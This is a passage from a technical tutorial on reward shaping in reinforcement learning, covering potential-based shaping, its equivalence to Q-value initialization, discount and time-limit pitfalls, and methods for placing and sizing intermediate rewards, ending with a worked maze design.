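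He et al. checked their theorem in a small tabular environment, where acting greedily on the values of random play found the same best sequence as Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration. This supports the theorem, but they were testing a training method rather than a way to predict difficulty.

### Which measure to use

If a program can list every state, I would calculate random-play values under both the old and the new rewards. I would first check whether the greedy action is still optimal and, if not, how many steps of lookahead are now needed to find an optimal action. For PPO, the effective horizon is the better guide to which of several designs will train fastest. For DQN, the planning window did better in the only direct test of added rewards, so I would calculate both measures and be cautious if they disagree.

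 A predicted change by a factor of two or three is too small to rely on for either algorithm.

When listing every state is impossible, random rollouts can provide a rough estimate. A designer can take a few states along a known solution, try each action there, play at random until the episode ends, and compare the average returns. Random play doesn't depend on the rewards, so the designer can rescore the same recorded episodes under any reward design that doesn't change when an episode ends. The recordings also show how often random play reaches the goal. If none of 3,000 episodes succeeds, the chance of success is probably below one in 1,000.

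In a deterministic task, another option is to run GORP itself. Its training time predicted which tasks would take PPO longer almost as well as the effective horizon did, and was typically within a factor of 7.3 of the number of steps PPO actually took.

When an agent starts from a pretrained policy, the rollouts should come from that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues trained PPO from pretrained policies on 82 BRIDGE tasks. They had pretrained the policies on recordings of human play for the Atari games and on other levels for Procgen. They then recalculated the bounds with the pretrained policy in place of random play. They report that the effective horizon accurately predicted the change in training time, while the covering length's predictions were far off.

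None of these estimates can detect a trap that forms later in training. To detect one, the designer needs a second set of episodes, from an agent that has learned to collect the small rewards and is still exploring with its usual noise. The share of these episodes that reach the goal directly estimates the probability that limits the myopic exploration gap. If this share is much lower than under random play, the added rewards are probably drawing the agent away from the goal.

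## Adding rewards without changing the task: potential-based shaping

Even if added rewards make exploration easier, the policy that earns the most under them may not solve the original task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal at the same time. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. The agent ended up riding in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, since it earned rewards on one half of every lap and lost nothing on the other. (Some later accounts, such as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), have it circling the goal.)

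Other agents have found similar loops. OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* describes a boat-racing game in which the agent earned rewards for hitting targets along the course. It circled, hitting the same targets again and again, instead of finishing the race. Murphy gives the example of a soccer player that earns a reward for touching the ball and might learn to touch it, let go and touch it again.

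Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, uses a row of four squares that leads to a goal. Moving into the goal gives a reward of 100, and every other move gives −1. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move to the right. A move right along the row now gives 2 and a move left still gives −1, so going back and forth earns 1 every two moves. Without discounting or a time limit, the agent can earn more this way than by reaching the goal. Discounting can hide the mistake. With γ = 0.99, the loop has a return of about 51 and the goal is still better, but with γ = 0.999 the loop has a return of about 501 and is better than the goal.

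If the designer also deducts 3 for every move to the left, the agent no longer gains reward from the loop. Going back and forth then gives a net reward of −2, as it did before.

### The policy-invariance theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. If Φ(s) is the potential assigned to state s, the designer adds

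$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each move from s to s′. In Klassen's example, γ is 1 and the potentials of the four squares are 0, 3, 6 and 9.

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The reward at step t is worth γᵗ times its face value, so the total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

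Each potential between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and once with a minus sign when it leaves, so the two cancel. If the final potential Φ(s_T) is zero however the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That term is the same for every policy because every policy starts from the same state.

The calculation also works from any later state. For every policy π, the new values are therefore

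$$V'^{\pi}(s) = V^{\pi}(s) - \Phi(s) \quad\text{and}\quad Q'^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the ranking of actions doesn't change. The best policy stays the best, and every other policy falls short of it by the same amount of return as before. In a task that never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero, so a bounded potential is enough for these results to hold.

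Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to be safe if the designer knows nothing about the task's dynamics or original rewards. Other rewards may still be harmless in a particular task, as the breadcrumbs on the way to the goal were.

The breadcrumb rewards are almost potential-based shaping. Let Φ be 1/26 times the number of breadcrumbs the agent has collected so far. Each new breadcrumb then raises Φ by exactly its reward, but the grid world never resets Φ to zero, so an agent that collects all four keeps 4/26. To make the rewards proper shaping, the designer would have to deduct the agent's total breadcrumb reward on the last move of the episode.

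### Neither measure of difficulty changes

In a tabular task, the myopic exploration gap depends on the rewards only through the returns of policies. If shaping changes all returns by the same amount, the differences between them stay the same, and so does the gap. Dann and colleagues state this result generally for potentials that are zero at both the start and the end. Deducting the breadcrumb rewards at the end raises the worst-case 1/α² from 43 million back to 2.7 × 10²¹, its value without those rewards.

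The effective horizon doesn't change either. The formula for Q′ above applies to random play as much as to any other policy, so $Q^1$ falls by Φ(s) for every action. If $Q^i$ falls by Φ(s), then without discounting the next step of lookahead gives

$$Q'^{\,i+1}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \max_{a'}\big(Q^i(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big) = Q^{i+1}(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

GORP compares sequences that all start from the same state, so each of its averages shifts by the same amount. Given the same random rollouts, it chooses the same actions, and it needs the same k and m as before. (The upper bound on H can still change, because it contains the values themselves and not only their differences.)

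The effective horizon did change when Laidlaw and colleagues tested added rewards, but they do not describe correcting the final potential. Without that correction, an agent that runs out of time two moves from the goal keeps more of the distance reward than one that runs out ten moves away. The experiment therefore tested partial credit for failed episodes as well as guidance along the way.

With the distance potential, this shouldn't change the best policy in a task that only rewards reaching the goal, because the potential is also highest there. The potentials for doors and objects are more likely to change it. If the agent can reach the goal without opening some door, opening it anyway earns a reward that no later penalty cancels, so going straight to the goal may no longer be optimal, depending on the layout and the time limit. Anyone reusing these tasks can check by calculating the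 optimal policies with and without the added rewards, since BRIDGE lists every state.

### Why shaping can still speed up learning

If neither measure changes, it seems odd that potential-based shaping often helps in practice. Dann and colleagues explain this with the binary tree in which one leaf earns a reward of 1. Give every node on the path to that leaf a potential of 1, except for the root, and give all other nodes 0. The first correct move now earns 1, and a wrong move later on the path costs 1. At the goal, the original reward and the loss of the potential cancel out. (The paper's appendix adds Φ(s) − Φ(s′), the reverse of the usual convention, so its potential is −1 on the path.)

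The gap for an agent that is wrong at every node is still exponentially small, but an agent that maximized only the next reward would act optimally. How fast an ε-greedy agent learns depends on the initial values in its table.

Suppose the estimates all start at 0. The agent soon tries the correct first move and raises that move's estimate to 1. At each later node on the path, both actions start at 0. If the agent takes the wrong one, that action's estimate drops to −1, and the agent prefers the other from then on. One mistake per node is enough, so the agent needs on the order of H/ε episodes. With H = 13, ε = 0.1 and random tie-breaking, it needs at most about 32 episodes on average, compared with 4,096 under the original goal reward.

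Now suppose all values start at −1. A wrong move on the path still gets an estimate of −1, but so does the correct move that the agent hasn't tried. The agent therefore learns nothing from the mistake and has to guess the remaining 11 moves, which takes at least 2,048 episodes on average. (The paper prints this number as $(1/2)^{H-2}$, but the inverse must be intended.) Once the agent has also tried the wrong first move, it has no preference there either, so the wait rises to about 4,096 episodes and the shaping gives no benefit.

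Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, had already proved the general connection. Take two Q-learning agents. One receives the shaping rewards and starts with the values Q₀(s,a). The other receives only the original rewards but starts with Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, every update changes their tables by the same amount. For the first update, the change is proportional to

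$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q_0(s',a') - Q_0(s,a)$$

for both agents. The only difference is whether the potentials come from the reward or from the table. After any number of updates, the two tables still differ by exactly Φ(s) in each state. Since this is the same for all actions in the state, ε-greedy and softmax agents choose each action with the same probability either way.

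In the tree, shaping with starting values of 0 is therefore equivalent to using the original reward with starting values of 1 on the path and 0 elsewhere, so the designer has in effect put the route into the agent's table. For the wrong moves on the path, these values are *optimistic*, meaning higher than the true values. When the agent tries a wrong move, its estimate drops, and the agent tries the other move next. With starting values of −1, no value in the equivalent table is above the true one, so no move turns out worse than its estimate.

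The potential helps because it confines the optimism to one path. If every value in the tree instead started at 1 under the original reward, the agent would have to try about half of the 4,096 leaves on average. Wiewiora notes that optimistic agents in deterministic tasks find the goal in time polynomial in the number of states and actions, but that can still be a long time in a tree with 8,191 states.

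Dann and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the starting values and not from ε-greedy exploration. Because their analysis holds for any starting values, it has to allow for bad ones and can't reflect the benefit of good ones. Neither measure can therefore predict how much a correctly implemented potential will help. If adding a potential improves the gap or the effective horizon, the final potential probably isn't zero.

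The connection also shows how deducting the breadcrumb rewards at the end affects a distracting trail. With starting values of 0, the agent still heads for the trail at first, because the moves it hasn't tried from there look better than they are. Each disappointing episode rules out another continuation. In a deterministic tabular problem, the trail's estimated value eventually falls back to zero and the agent no longer prefers it. Without the deduction, the trail does earn 4/26, so the agent stays trapped.

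### Discounting can reverse the sign of the guidance

An agent that uses a discount factor needs the γ in the formula for F. If the designer leaves it out and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the potentials no longer cancel. In an endless task, the total becomes

$$-\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t),$$

so the agent receives a small payment of (1 − γ)Φ(s) for every step it spends in a state. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 9, staying put earns 0.09 per step. This can add up to nearly 9, which may be enough to compete with the goal.

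The correct formula preserves the best policy, but individual rewards can mislead an agent early in learning. Suppose the goal in a 25-by-25 grid is 48 moves away, γ is 0.95, and the potential rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal. From the 21st move onwards, each step towards the goal earns a negative shaping reward, because discounting takes away more than the step adds. A step away from the goal earns even less, so the agent will eventually rank the actions correctly. But if its value estimates start at zero, the first time it takes a correct step in this region, the estimate for that action falls below those for the actions it hasn't tried.

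Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this happens. If all Q-values start at Q_init, the first update raises an estimate only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q_init. For the quickest learning, the shaped reward should be above this threshold for steps to a higher potential and below it for all other steps.

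Even a perfect potential can fail this test. If Φ is the optimal value function V*, the best action always has a shaped reward of exactly 0 and every other action has a negative one. Müller and Kudenko tried this in a 25-by-25 grid. Agents that started with all values at 1 or −1 still hadn't settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. Agents that started at 0 did well quickly but took much longer to become stable, because a correct action they had already found looked no better than an untried one. Starting values slightly below 0 fixed this. The binary tree behaves the same way. A wrong move there has a shaped reward of −1, so starting values of −1 are too low, but −0.5 would work.

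The problem with the evenly rising potential is easy to fix. A step towards the goal earns a positive shaping reward if it multiplies the potential by more than 1/γ, which is an increase of about 5.3% for γ = 0.95. Müller and Kudenko therefore let the potential grow exponentially, by a factor of 32 over its full range, or about 7.5% per move on a 48-move route.

### Shifting the potential

A constant reward for each step can also push all shaped rewards to the same side of the threshold. If every move costs 1 and the potential lies between 0 and 1, even a good move has a negative total. Müller and Kudenko correct this by adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones:

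$$\Phi_b(s) = \Phi(s) + \frac{b}{\gamma - 1}, \qquad b = (1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}} - r_\infty,$$

where r_∞ is the ordinary reward per step. The shift adds exactly b to every shaped reward until the last move. For a step reward of −1, starting values of 0 and γ = 0.95, b is 1 and the designer lowers every potential by 20.

The last move is different because the final potential must stay at zero. In this example, ending the episode adds a reward of 20 wherever it happens. The added rewards still have the same discounted total over the episode for every policy, but a learning agent receives a large reward for stopping.

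In their grid-world experiments, Müller and Kudenko used ε = 0.05, γ = 0.95 and starting values of −1, 0 and 1. When only the goal gave a reward, the agents reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if b matched the starting values. When every move cost 1, the matching b was again the only one that worked, but some of the five runs failed completely. In the failed runs, the agents had collected the large final reward when an episode timed out after 250 moves, and they kept returning to the square where that had happened.

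Those failures are consistent with the theorem, which applies when the state includes the time remaining. These agents observed only which square they were on, so they treated the reward for running out of time as a property of the square.

The shift also helped DQN. In Mountain Car, where the agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it gets an underpowered car up a hill, it solved the task reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1, and did best with b = 1, the value given by the formula. In Cart Pole, where the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright, shaping with b at or below zero worked better than no shaping, while positive values led to almost immediate failure.

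These results fit the theory but could have another explanation. With γ = 0.99, b = 1 adds a reward of about 100 for ending an episode, which helps in Mountain Car because the episode ends at the goal. A negative b penalises ending an episode, which helps in Cart Pole because the episode ends when the pole falls. The experiments don't separate this effect from the improved guidance at each step.

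### Time limits and bootstrapping

Many training programs cut episodes short only to save time, although the task has no time limit. Müller and Kudenko set the potential to zero at these cut-offs too. This is correct if the agent is trained as though the task ended there, with no further reward.

But an agent can also *bootstrap*, which means that it uses its own value estimate for the last state in place of the rewards it would have received later. With shaping, that estimate approaches V(s′) − Φ(s′), so it already includes the deduction of the potential. The shaping reward should then use the ordinary Φ(s′), and the two cancel:

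$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\big(V(s') - \Phi(s')\big) = r + \gamma V(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Setting the final potential to zero as well would deduct it twice. Bootstrapping at training cut-offs should also remove the artificial reward that trapped some agents in the grid.

### Neural networks and potentials that change

Wiewiora's equivalence is exact only when the values are stored in a table and the potential is fixed. In a neural network, each update also changes the estimates for states the agent hasn't visited, so updates may overwrite the starting values before they can guide the agent. The agent still receives the shaping reward at every visit. Wiewiora also suggests that shaping may help an agent whose network can't represent the state well, because the potential can be any function of the state, even one the network couldn't learn.

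PPO has no table of Q-values, but it trains a second network to estimate V(s) and compares what happened with that estimate. For a single step, the comparison is

$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s) = r + \gamma\big[V(s') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[V(s) + \Phi(s)\big].$$

Shaping therefore has the same effect as adding Φ to the value network's output. This can help a lot early in training, when the network has learned little, and less once its estimates are accurate. If the agent judges actions only by the full return to the end of the episode, the shaping rewards after state s always add up to −Φ(s), whatever the agent does. They can make learning more or less noisy, but they don't show which action is better.

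A designer who doesn't know a good potential can let the agent learn one. *SLOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. These agents simulate many action sequences and keep those with the highest predicted returns. If success is rare and every predicted return is close to zero, the choice is nearly random. SLOPE takes the highest Q-value in each state from a slowly updated copy of the agent's Q-network, multiplies it by a constant and uses the result as the potential. The agent then trains its reward model on the shaped rewards, which vary between states even when the original rewards are all zero.

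With ordinary averaging, a few successes among many failures would barely raise the potential. SLOPE therefore trains the Q-values towards the upper part of the range of returns. Li and colleagues report that it consistently outperformed leading methods on more than 30 tasks with sparse, semi-sparse and dense rewards, and they also tested it on real robots. The method also uses demonstrations and other changes to training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the potential. The demonstrations matter because a learned potential can't lead the agent towards a success that is missing from the data.

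Li and colleagues prove that each version of the potential leaves the best policy unchanged while the agent holds that version fixed. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a broader 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee holds even if the potential changes during an episode. The potentials still cancel as long as the agent uses the same potential for a state when it leaves as when it entered. But Wiewiora's equivalence does not hold when the potential keeps changing, because no single set of starting values can replace it.

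### A checklist for implementing a potential

1. Make Φ a function of the state, including anything it depends on, such as the time left or the objects collected so far. Murphy describes an extension in which Φ also depends on the action. The agent must then add Φ(s,a) back to its Q-values before choosing, because the potential no longer shifts all actions equally.
2. Use γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with the same γ that the agent uses for learning.
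3. Set Φ(s′) to zero at every real ending, including failures and any time limit that is part of the task. In the latter case, let the agent observe the time left.
4. If a cut-off only serves to save training time, bootstrap from the last state and use its ordinary potential.
5. Calculate the shaped reward for a step forward, a step back and standing still, both near the start and near the goal. Compare each with (1 − γ)Q_init. If progress falls below this threshold, shift the potential or let it grow faster.
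6. Calculate the shaped reward for the last move in the same way. In a task that only rewards the goal, the potential just before the goal should be smaller than the goal reward if the Q-values start at zero. Otherwise, the agent's first success will look like a loss.
7. Don't clip the shaped rewards. If the potential rises by 1 three times and then falls by 3, clipping to the range from −1 to 1 turns a loop that earns nothing into one that earns 2.
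8. If the potential changes during training and the agent reuses old experience, store the original rewards and recalculate the shaping rewards for each update.
9. Run a few hundred random episodes with the potential held fixed and add up the discounted shaping rewards in each. Every episode that really ended should give −Φ(s₀), whether or not it reached the goal. For an episode that the program cut short, the total should be γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

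## Choosing where to put intermediate rewards and how large to make them

Potential-based shaping stops added rewards from changing the best policy, but the designer still has to choose where the potential rises and by how much. Adding a potential changes Laud and DeJong's *reward horizon*, which is the number of decisions an agent makes before its rewards are enough to pick the right action. It doesn't change the myopic exploration gap or the effective horizon, so those measures don't help with choosing the potential.

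### The reward horizon

Suppose an agent judges its options only by the rewards of the next H steps. A task has a reward horizon of H if two conditions hold in every state that the best policy visits:

1. The policy that earns the most over those H steps begins with the action that is best for the whole task, apart from a small permitted chance of error.
2. The returns aren't too noisy. If one adds the variances of the best H-step policy and any rival, and divides by the difference between their average returns, the result stays below a fixed limit.

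The reward horizon is close to the effective planning window, which also ignores all later rewards but has no condition on noise.

Laud and DeJong built a simple algorithm around this idea. In a state it doesn't yet know, the agent tries every H-step policy equally often, adopts the first action of the best one and marks the state as known. In known states, it takes the action it has adopted. The exploration needed in each state grows exponentially with H. In a deterministic task with four actions, there are 4 sequences to try per state if H is 1, 1,024 if H is 5 and about a billion if H is 15. But the learning time grows only slightly faster than linearly with the number of states a good policy visits, and doesn't depend on the total number of states.

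To see whether an ordinary agent also benefits, they used Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration to train a simulated two-legged walker to walk as far as possible in episodes of about 30 actions. The walker received a shaping reward after every action, an average of the shaping rewards after every 5 or 15 actions, or no shaping reward. Its average distance first reached 11 metres after 1,400 episodes with a shaping reward after every action, 2,700 with one every 5 actions, 4,500 with one every 15, and 7,000 without shaping.

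The order is as predicted, but the slowdown is far from exponential. The delay may not explain all of the slowdown, because the walker received the average of the shaping rewards instead of their sum, which also shrank the total added reward to about a fifth or a fifteenth.

Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, varied the reward horizon more systematically in a 100-by-100 grid where moves did not always have their intended result. He used potentials that gave accurate feedback only once every H moves. An ε-greedy Q-learning agent needed about 800,000 moves to learn a good route when H was 12 and about 3.5 million when H was 34. Learning time probably grew this slowly because each move had a reward of −1, which made initial values near zero optimistic.

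### Opportunity value

Laud also worked out which shaping reward gives the shortest possible horizon. He calls it *opportunity value*:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s),$$

where V* is the value function of the best policy. This is shaping with the perfect potential that Müller and Kudenko tested. In a deterministic task, a single shaped reward is enough to tell the best action from the others, so the reward horizon is 1, but learning is still sensitive to the starting values. When Laud drew the starting Q-values at random from between −75 and 75, multiplying the shaped reward by 2 or 10 made learning faster, because the differences between actions then outweighed the random ones sooner.

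A short horizon doesn't help if the rewards favor the wrong actions. Laud notes that a very large reward for an arbitrary action also produces a horizon of 1. He therefore requires the action that looks best within the horizon to be nearly the best in the original task as well.

Opportunity value is an ideal, because it depends on V*, and a designer who knows V* has almost solved the task. As a practical substitute, Laud gives a few subgoals a high potential and all other states a low one. In one test, he placed subgoals along the left and top walls of the grid, with only rough guesses of their values. The agent still learned faster than it did without shaping, and it learned faster when the subgoals were closer together. With subgoals four squares apart, performance later dropped slightly, perhaps because the subgoals on the left wall drew the agent back towards that wall.

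### Finding rewards by linear programming

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, let a computer search for the rewards. The designer specifies the target policy, and the program looks for rewards that make it both optimal and easy to learn. Two quantities define "easy":

- The *action gap* is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. If it is small, minor errors in the estimates can reverse the ranking.
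- The *subjective discount* is the lowest discount factor to which one could reduce γ with the target policy remaining optimal all the way down. A low value means that an agent could ignore the distant future and still act correctly.

The expected return of a fixed policy is a sum of the rewards weighted by the discounted number of visits to each state, so the search is a linear program. It chooses a reward between −1 and 1 for each kind of state to maximize the action gap δ. The target action must beat every other action by at least δ in every state, under both the real discount factor and a lower one. The researchers then look for the lowest discount factor that still allows a gap of at least 0.01.

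The table compares several rewards on a chain of 60 states, where the agent starts at one end, the goal is at the other and γ is 0.95. The last column converts the subjective discount γ̃ into a rough number of steps, 1/(1 − γ̃).

| Reward | Subjective discount | Steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| −1 per step | 0.925 | 13 |
| −1 per step, +1 at the goal | 0.924 | 13 |
| the same, but −0.7 at every third state | 0.951 | 20 |
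| subgoal rewards that rise towards the goal | 0.823 | 6 |
| a separate reward for every state | 0.213 | 1.3 |

When the only reward was +1 at the goal, the action gap was 0.0024, which is below the threshold.

Adding the constant subgoal reward of −0.7 made Q-learning slower than rewarding only the goal and penalizing each step. A calculation suggests that this is because pacing back and forth beside a subgoal is almost as good as walking to the goal. An agent that paces receives the milder −0.7 penalty every second move, while one that walks on receives it every third move. From the first subgoal, walking to the goal has a return of about −16.97 and pacing forever about −17.08, and turning back once before walking to the goal lowers the return by only about 0.01. If the subgoals gave −0.65, pacing would be the better policy. Rewards that rise towards the goal avoid this problem, and the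 agent learned much faster with them.

Sowerby and colleagues explain that the intermediate rewards in the program's dense solution are all negative so that the agent doesn't prefer them to the goal. The agent can revisit the intermediate states repeatedly, so positive rewards there could create a loop like the one in Klassen's example. Negative rewards also make starting values of zero optimistic.

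Their clearest evidence against judging rewards by density comes from comparing two equally dense rewards, each of which gave every state in the chain its own value. One was the program's solution, with a subjective discount of 0.213. For the other, the researchers chose values that made the action gap nearly zero, and Q-learning did much worse with it.

The linear program needs the target policy and the exact effects of every action. In a later paper, Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, call this impractical and offer a simpler rule. The designer sorts the states into tiers from worst to best and gives tier i a reward $r_i$ such that

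$$r_i < \frac{r_{i+1}}{1-\gamma} \le 0.$$

The penalty for one step in a tier is then larger than the total discounted penalty for staying in the next tier forever, so the agent has an incentive to move up as soon as possible. With γ = 0.9 and five tiers, the rewards could be −1.111, −0.111, −0.011, −0.001 and 0. Zhou and colleagues prove that no policy can improve on the optimal policy under such rewards in how quickly and reliably it reaches the goal, or in how well it avoids the worst states, without doing worse on at least one of these measures. In three MiniGrid tasks, PPO learned faster with three tiers than with a plain step penalty.

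More tiers helped in two of these tasks, but in the third, having more than five slowed learning, probably because the rewards grow so quickly from tier to tier. After scaling to the range from −1 to 0, the rewards of the better tiers were almost all zero, and the network couldn't distinguish them.

### Pruning the search with a rough value estimate

A designer may have a rough idea of how valuable each state is without knowing V* exactly. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, analyse an estimate Ṽ that is never too high and is too low by at most a factor of β:

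$$\tilde V(s) \le V^*(s) \le \beta\,\tilde V(s).$$

They add this estimate to UCBVI, an algorithm that explores strategically by giving a bonus to actions it has seldom tried. Their version makes the bonus proportional to Ṽ and caps estimated values at βṼ(s). If an action looks worse than the best alternative even at this cap, the agent soon stops taking it, and so stops visiting any state it can reach only through such actions.

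For example, suppose an agent stands in the middle of a long corridor with 20 moves left. The goal is five moves to the left and gives a reward of 1 on arrival and on every move after that. Going straight to the goal earns 16, while taking one step to the right first earns 14. If β is 1.1, the upper limit after that step is at most 15.4, so the agent can rule out the whole right half of the corridor. If β is 1.2, the limit may be as high as 16.8, and the agent is certain to rule out going further right only at the fourth step in that direction.

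Gupta and colleagues prove that the main term of the regret then depends on the number of remaining states rather than the total number. In their simulations, the gain was much larger in a corridor with a useless half than in one where every path led towards the goal. Cutting off high values generally helped more than scaling the bonus.

This result doesn't carry over directly to a myopic agent. The proof requires the agent to overestimate the value of what it hasn't tried, because the upper limit works by cutting off those overestimates. An ε-greedy agent whose Q-values start at zero has no such overestimates and no bonus to scale, and its random actions will keep taking it into the useless half. In a deterministic tabular task, it could get part of the benefit if its Q-values started at βṼ, which by Wiewiora's equivalence is the same as starting them at zero and using βṼ as a potential.

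### Shortening the planning horizon

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use a guess at V* in a way that does suit common myopic algorithms. They call the guess a heuristic, h(s), and change both the reward and the discount factor:

$$\tilde r = r + (1-\lambda)\gamma\,h(s'), \qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma.$$

At λ = 1, the agent faces the original task. At λ = 0, it looks only one step ahead and relies on the heuristic for everything after that. λ starts low and rises towards 1 during training. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the agent looks about 17 steps ahead instead of 100. Potential-based shaping with the same heuristic does not change γ, so the agent still has to learn the long-run consequences itself.

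The price is bias. Cheng and colleagues split the final policy's shortfall into two parts, one from not having fully learned the modified task and one from having learned a modified task at all. A lower λ reduces the first part and can increase the second. If the heuristic is wrong by at most e in every state, after adding the best constant, the bias is at most

$$\frac{(1-\lambda\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,e,$$

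or about 35e in the example above. The bias disappears at λ = 1, whatever the heuristic.

A heuristic's values matter less for their accuracy than for whether they rank the states correctly. In a chain of ten states, the best policy accepts a penalty to reach later rewards, while a small reward lies nearby in the other direction. With λ = 0.5, an agent found the best policy when its heuristic used the values of a random policy, but not when it used those of a short-sighted policy, even though the short-sighted policy earned more than the random one.

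The researchers also tested the method on simulated robots with SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that explores by sampling from a noisy policy. On a reaching task with a sparse reward, they used the distance to the target as the heuristic. SAC struggled on its own and with potential-based shaping, but learned much faster with the modified reward and discount. On four tasks with dense rewards, they learned the heuristic from earlier data. The gain was small for one robot, and another may have settled on a worse policy. They tuned the λ schedule separately for each task, which gave their method some advantage.

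### A worked design for a small maze

Suppose a maze has a winding corridor, 12 moves from start to goal, with four-square dead ends branching off at squares 5 and 8. Moves always work. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise ends after 24 moves. The agent is ε-greedy with four actions and ε = 0.1, and returns are undiscounted.

Good candidates for subgoals are squares that the agent has to pass on any route to the goal. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) prove in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* that if the agent must visit all subgoals in a fixed order, rewarding them doesn't prevent it from learning the shortest path. Where there are several routes, it may learn a longer one. The reward horizon explains why squares 6 and 9 are especially useful. They lie one move past a junction, so the agent finds out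 immediately whether it turned the right way.

When the route is unknown, an algorithm can choose the subgoals. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) does this with a separately trained value function that predicts which later states count as progress. Because the method learns from recorded data, the paper offers no evidence about exploration.

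**Spacing the rewards.** Adding a breadcrumb at square 3 to those at squares 6 and 9 places a reward every three moves on the way to the goal. Zhai and colleagues show that the number of planning rounds needed to find a successful policy falls from the total distance (12 here) to the longest gap (3). Their analysis assumes that the agent already knows the maze, so the evidence on exploration has to come from the calculations for myopic agents. The table divides a total reward of 0.3 among different numbers of breadcrumbs. The waits count only episodes without a wasted move, so they should be shorter when the agent has time to spare. The last column is for an agent that prefers a wrong action at every square.

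| Spacing | Breadcrumbs | Each worth | Untrained agent's wait (episodes) | Rough 1/α² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | – | 17 million | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| 6 | 1 | 0.3 | 10,600 | 4.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 4 | 2 | 0.15 | 1,080 | 1.1 × 10⁸ |
| 3 | 3 | 0.1 | 376 | 6.4 × 10⁶ |
| 2 | 5 | 0.06 | 147 | 440,000 |
| 1 | 11 | 0.027 | 76 | 54,000 |

Closer spacing helps even though each breadcrumb carries a smaller reward, and the break-even spacing calculated earlier is far too wide to matter here. Spacing the breadcrumbs evenly is just as important, because three breadcrumbs at squares 1, 2 and 3 would leave a gap of nine moves and a wait of about 331,000 episodes. A spacing of three squares rather than one or two is a practical choice. It is fast enough for this maze, and closer spacing would add more breadcrumbs that the designer could misplace.

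**The intermediate rewards should total less than the goal's value.** The three breadcrumbs add up to 0.3, so an agent that never reaches the goal earns at most 0.3, while one that reaches it earns at least 1. The best policy therefore still reaches the goal. The margin would matter more if moves could fail, because a safe policy that collects 0.3 would beat a risky route without breadcrumbs that reaches the goal less than 30% of the time.

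The cap isn't always necessary. In a small Pacman game, Zhai and colleagues gave a reward of 10 for each food pellet and 10 for winning, so the pellets together were worth more than the win. After 500 episodes of Q-learning, the agent won 57.8% of its games, compared with 0.1% without pellet rewards. The agent cannot win without eating every pellet, so collecting pellets never conflicts with winning. In the maze, the cap is useful because a breadcrumb might lie off the route.

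The exact figure is based only on practice. *InfoFlow* (2025) weights its subgoal rewards to sum to 0.3 when training search agents, and the prompt *RDA* (2026) uses to have a language model write rewards specifies a large, one-time reward for success. Neither paper derives a ratio. The cap also doesn't help an ε-greedy agent escape a distracting trail.

**Each intermediate reward should be given only once.** In an example from Zhai and colleagues, the agent can collect a subgoal's reward of 100 again on every move, so it never goes to the goal, where the reward is only 10. Adding a reward of 1 for every move survived had a similar effect in the Pacman experiment: the agent won only 12.9% of its games after 2,500 episodes, compared with 98.4% for the same pellet reward without the survival reward.

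An agent can revisit the squares of a maze, so the program has to record which breadcrumbs it has already rewarded. The agent must be able to observe this record too, or the same move will seem to give a reward at random. Here, a count from 0 to 3 is enough, which turns the maze's 21 squares into at most 84 states. *ERA* (2025) also rewards each subgoal only the first time, and *StructRL* (2026) additionally requires that the agent has completed all earlier steps on which the subgoal depends. This maze doesn't need that extra condition because the agent can only reach the breadcrumbs in order along the corridor.

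**Side branches need checking.** Suppose the designer had also put a breadcrumb worth 0.1 at the end of the first dead end. The detour takes eight moves, so the agent could collect the breadcrumb and still reach the goal in 20 moves. The best policy would make the detour and earn 1.4 instead of 1.3, despite the cap. With a limit of 18 moves, the agent would have to choose between that breadcrumb and the goal, and it could learn to collect the breadcrumb before it learned to reach the goal.

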